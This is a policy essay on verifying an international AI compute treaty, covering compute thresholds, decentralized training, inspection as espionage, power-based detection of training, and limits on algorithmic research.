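The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computation used for frontier models has doubled roughly every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. It cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Regulators who want to watch only the most advanced models have to keep raising the threshold, whereas a treaty meant to hold capabilities constant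 would need to lower it over time.

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization, offered an answer to criticism like Hooker's. They argued that a threshold should serve as a first filter and shouldn't determine by itself what developers have to do. Developers can estimate training computation before they start, and regulators can use the estimate to decide which models to examine more closely. This is a good defense of thresholds in regulation, where tests and audits can follow. It is a weaker defense of a treaty like MIRI's, where the threshold largely decides whether a run is legal.

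Heim later worked on the RAND study by Baker and colleagues, who concede that no fixed limit on computation or capability is likely to hold indefinitely. Chips become faster and more plentiful while algorithms improve, so violations keep getting easier. They would use verification to monitor systems at or near the frontier, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip manufacturing and perhaps expensive experiments with algorithms.

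This concession rules out a permanent ban that relies on a single number, but not a temporary one, which would last longer if governments could also slow research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues also expect that unforeseen developments could disrupt their verification methods, and they want an agreement that can adapt.

### Training spread across many sites

Satellite monitoring relies on finding large buildings, but a developer can divide a training run among many small ones. The chips then have to exchange their updates over the internet, which is much slower than the cables inside a data center, but newer methods let each site work alone for longer between exchanges. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens by computers on three continents. By the rule of thumb given earlier, that took about 6×10^22 FLOP,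 or 6 percent of MIRI's limit.

Decentralized training is a serious problem for detection near that limit. Five of the 16-chip groups that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could together reach 10^24 FLOP in a year if they lost no time to communication, and ten could do it if they lost half their time. The draft counts connected chips as one cluster wherever they are, so such a network would be illegal, but satellites would not detect it.

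Larger runs need far more accomplices. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in six months would take about 16,000 H100s, or 1,000 groups of sixteen, even if no time were lost. If half the time were lost, it would take 2,000 groups. Someone would have to buy and install all those chips and keep everyone involved quiet.

Daley treats distributed training as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding a hidden cluster. Inspectors would have to trace chips to their owners and add up what each owner did with them, wherever the chips were. The roughly one million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate are untraced are therefore more worrying than hidden clusters.

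A customer could also divide a job among several cloud companies, none of which would see enough of it to become suspicious. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for training computation, without an independent technical way to check them. Meters built into chips would help, but he cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in a few places, which would make it harder for governments to require the meters.

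### Inspection as espionage

Better monitoring technology would reduce many of these difficulties. Daley argues that it could also make an agreement harder to reach.

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than seismological findings. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The governments disagreed about other matters too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

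Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. A government needs to see enough of its rival's activities to judge whether it is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. The problem is worst when permitted and prohibited work take place in the same building, as they do in an AI data center.

AI could make this worse because it helps analysts draw conclusions from small pieces of data. A series of brief compliance reports might reveal how often a company runs experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the data and analyze them years later with better tools.

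A government that fears this will disclose less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country will cite that doubt and demand more access, which will give the first government more to fear. During the test-ban debate, for example, opponents stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was physically possible, but whether it was practical depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side emphasized the assumptions that suited it.

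Harack (2026) replies in *AI Verification* that agreed programs like those described earlier can do much of a human inspector's work, because a program, unlike a person, can delete everything except the result. He considers today's confidential computing secure enough for commercial models, but he admits it might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China and wants a more secure version for state secrets.

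Even a perfect program would not fully answer Daley's objection. An intelligence agency could still combine the permitted results with satellite images, job advertisements and purchasing records. Governments would still have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept.

Daley still thinks limited monitoring is worth pursuing. He wants both sides to test what each method detects and what information it leaks before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did similar work for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades, which he considers far too slow for AI.

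The agreement he uses as his example is also weaker than a ban. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but both could keep building more capable systems. Even this would appeal only to governments that expect any lead to be temporary, because a government that expected its lead to become a lasting monopoly would have little reason to warn its rival.

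## Can training, fine-tuning and research be told apart in practice?

Three 2026 studies begin the kind of testing Daley asks for by trying to distinguish training from inference, the easiest case. Their results are encouraging, but they help much less with fine-tuning and hardly at all with research.

### Training or inference

Training leaves physical traces because it includes steps that inference doesn't. Calculating the corrections to the weights roughly triples the energy a chip uses per token. The chip's power draw then dips briefly while it rewrites the weights, a step that depends mostly on memory speed. When many chips train one model, they all pause about once a second to exchange updates, and the site's power draw falls by roughly 30 percent during each pause. Chips that answer customers' questions have no shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish all the time.

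Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for these traces in nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200, a generation newer than the H100. Of these, 867 were training runs, and the researchers disguised 421 of them as something else. The other 537 runs were inference or unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

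In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single H200, a close relative of the H100, and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and tested their classifier on models that were not in its training data.

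A meter on a whole building would be easier to install than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied this option with simulated data, because measurements from real data centers are proprietary. In the simulation, one large job used 90 percent of the power that went to AI. The detector was meant to tell from five minutes of readings whether that job was training or inference, using a technique from sonar that can follow a rhythm even when its speed drifts.

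| Study | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 27% detected in five minutes, and at least 87% within a day |

The detector in the first study did worst against evaders who knew how it worked. After Rahman and Tajdari retrained it on their disguises, it caught all of them. A real inspector could retrain it only on disguises she had already discovered. Training on several chips at once was much harder to hide, and the detector caught at least 99.6 percent of it even when the disguise was new. This matters because a frontier model needs thousands of chips.

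Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught at least 99 percent of training under three of their four disguises. They raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent by adding a rule that checks for the dip when the chip rewrites the weights. They wrote this rule after seeing the detector perform poorly, so the detection rate may be lower for a new disguise.

The four disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. The most effective one in the simulation required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result, although Kimpson and colleagues measured this only on a tiny model. That might deter a company racing its competitors, but it might not deter a government with plenty of spare chips. About one in eight of the best-hidden simulated runs would probably have escaped this detector however long the monitoring lasted.

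False alarms are a problem for honest operators. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook about 3 percent of other work for training. At a site running only inference on 100,000 chips, that rate would wrongly flag about 3,000, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips or over longer periods. A building meter with a 1 percent error rate on each five-minute reading would raise about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine a whole day's readings before raising an alarm, which lowers the rate to about 0.1 percent per run. In April 2026, Ansari could find no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The figures above are a start, but real sites may run more innocent work with a regular rhythm, such as processing documents in bulk.

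The first study also depends on honest readings. An operator who controls a chip's software could report false ones, and the tamper-resistant hardware that would prevent this doesn't exist yet. The cable sensor and the building meter, by contrast, would belong to the inspectors. Mauricio Baker and Gabriel Kulp had considered workload classification too coarse for any of the four checks in the 2025 RAND study. They have since helped to show that it can work quite well for the narrower question of whether a large group of chips is training something.

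### Fine-tuning or new training

Fine-tuning updates a model's weights, as training from scratch does, so it sets off the same detectors. Rahman and Tajdari simply counted it as training. Gargiulo and Kulp used trained models that anyone can download, so all the "training" they recorded was further training.

In the simulation, four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs ran in the background whether the main job was training or inference, so the detector couldn't identify the main job just by picking up signs of training. Fine-tuning had a somewhat slower rhythm than other training, but the two ranges overlapped. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would also react to permitted fine-tuning. It would therefore raise an alarm every day at a site where hospitals routinely fine-tune medical models on a daily basis.

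Two runs can also differ in legality even if they use the same chips for the same number of days and produce identical meter readings. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a developer could train a new model with 5×10^23 FLOP if inspectors approved. Using the same amount of compute to further train a model that predates the agreement would be illegal, because the limit for such models is lower.

To tell these runs apart, an inspector needs to know:

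- the starting weights, which show whether the run is building a new model or changing an old one;
- the code, which shows how the run changes the weights;
- the data, which help her judge whether a supposedly medical model is really a general one;
- the total computation, including earlier runs on the same model.

Besides the code and data, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors an estimate of the computation for any run above 10^22 FLOP and, on request, copies of the partly trained model. Inspectors could not take any data out of the building. The draft doesn't mention starting weights, but it lets the treaty's technical body ask for any other documents it needs. If the model showed worrying abilities, this body could order a pause. Below 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would have none of these rights, so they would first need a way to confirm that a run was that small.

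A power meter alone can't tell training, fine-tuning and research apart. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy an A100, an older Nvidia chip, uses per arithmetic operation. The figure ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves. Even within one common 16-bit format, the most energy-intensive operations used twice as much energy as the least intensive. An inspector who knows the total energy therefore has only a rough idea of how many operations the chip performed.

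They calculated that a perfect meter could miss hidden work equal to at most 116 percent of everything the chip could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips work faster in less precise formats. They also constructed a schedule that could hide at least 41 percent. With the strictest additional measures they considered, which included re-running the declared work, the upper limit fell to 5.9 percent.

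Even 5.9 percent is a lot at a large site. If the same percentage applied to H100s, a site with 100,000 of them might be able to hide 10^24 FLOP in about two days. Inspectors can use power readings to decide where to look, but they would still need the records and re-running described earlier to determine how large a run was.

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction even harder, because the model's many attempts at a problem are inference and only the learning from them changes the weights. Suppose the software keeps one attempt in ten to learn from. By the rule of thumb given earlier, it uses 20 FLOP per weight to generate ten tokens for every 6 FLOP per weight it uses to learn from one. If a compute limit counted only the learning, a developer could do more than four times as much reinforcement learning under the same limit.

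MIRI's draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run but doesn't specify whether the model's attempts at tasks count as part of the run. They probably should, since the model couldn't learn without them. If they do, inspectors would have to know which of a site's inference served customers and which was part of a training run, although the chips do the same thing in both cases. None of the three detection studies lists reinforcement learning among the ordinary training it tested.

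### Permitted or restricted research

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, catalogs 28 candidate methods for enforcing limits on research. He deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should ban. This makes the catalog useful for many possible treaties, but it also means nobody can say how well most methods would work. If the rule were "no new training," the detectors above would be a good start, but Scher expects most realistic rules to be harder to enforce by classifying what chips do.

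Measuring computation wouldn't help much either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, or less than about 10^21 FLOP in total. Nine needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

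The best-known example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its inventors at Google used about 4×10^19 FLOP for the experiments they published in 2017. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, could repeat all of those experiments in under two hours.

Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, concludes that limits on computation alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the innovations took more computation than the figures show, but researchers with plenty of chips also had little reason to limit their use. The computation used to develop new innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors would have a much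 better chance of noticing the work.

Finding an idea also differs from benefiting from it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Most of the other improvements they tested gave small gains that did not grow with scale.

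Gundlach and colleagues then estimated where the progress between 2012 and 2023 came from. They attribute 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more at larger scales: the transformer and a better way to divide computation between making a model larger and giving it more data. This estimate involves a long extrapolation, because the largest model in their experiments had only 29 million weights.

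The two studies are compatible. A secret group with a few chips could have invented the transformer, but it would have needed far more chips to get most of the benefit. Even confirming that an idea works at scale may take a larger cluster, since many ideas that work in small experiments work less well in large ones.

Inspectors could use this by reviewing training on the large clusters they already monitor. Scher proposes checking the code for methods that are new and relevant to frontier AI. Finding one would mean that someone had probably done restricted research, perhaps at a site the inspectors had never seen. MIRI's draft would apply this check to runs above 10^22 FLOP, using its list of approved techniques.

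An AI reviewer could do the checking without exposing trade secrets, but inspectors would have to make sure that nobody could fool it and that it saw all the code. Better training data would also be harder to spot than a new algorithm. The review would not stop anyone from using a new method on a large cluster that the inspectors didn't know about.

This is still one of the more promising proposals, because it starts from a run that inspectors can see. But the reviewer would also flag innocent researchers, such as the rare-disease team described earlier if it used its new data-saving method in a large run. A person would then have to decide whether the method mattered for general AI.

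### When AI does the research

Most of these methods depend on research needing people. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. If the research became a crime, he expects effort on it to fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most effective tools for finding secret projects.

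AI systems that can do the research themselves would undermine this approach. A secret project now needs experts and chips, but it would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, so inspectors would have almost nobody to interview. The detectors described above wouldn't help much, because they would classify the AI's design work as inference, and its experiments might be too small to notice.

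Inspectors could use software to scan the prompts and outputs of every model on monitored chips for restricted research. AI companies already screen their services for prohibited uses. Scher thinks that adding AI research to those uses would be fairly easy, but that proving to outsiders that the screening covered everything would be hard. The screening would also have to cover almost every relevant cluster, because running a model takes relatively few chips.

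Another option is to allow chips to run only approved models. This would require evidence that those models can't do restricted research, which today's tests can't reliably provide. Governments could also try to prevent anyone from building models that can do such research. One of Scher's examples is a rule limiting computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data. Such a rule would come too late for existing models and would make new ones worse at ordinary programming.

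How much a secret group could achieve with automated researchers depends partly on whether it would run short of computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding and considers an extreme version of it, in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough training computation to use them. In that case, even a sudden, large improvement in algorithms would have a limited effect until developers acquired more chips.

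The paper also suggests, less reassuringly, that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scales because their companies kept buying more chips. Under a treaty, they would have good reason to look for algorithms that work well on small clusters, and automated researchers could search much faster. We can't tell from the historical record how many such algorithms there are to find.

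### The cost to legitimate research

Checking on research means watching people as well as machines. Scher's catalog includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure offices without personal devices, search warrants, sting operations and review of papers before publication. It also includes polygraphs, although scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening. He warns that governments could use some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Well-meaning officials could also do damage by applying the rules badly.

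The danger is greatest where the definition of restricted research is vague. A scientist who can't tell whether her project is legal may abandon it, and an official who dislikes her may rule it illegal. Registering her plans could give her an answer before she starts, but nobody can reliably predict what a line of research will lead to. Automated checks that involve a person only when something looks wrong would be less intrusive than a permanent auditor, if false alarms were rare.

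Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because a handful of people could control superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. They also argue that leaving research unrestricted would eventually require more surveillance. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, home computers will eventually be able to run dangerous training, and they consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable even if it is possible. A narrower ban would spare more scientists from monitoring now, but algorithms would improve faster, so dangerous training would become possible on home computers sooner.
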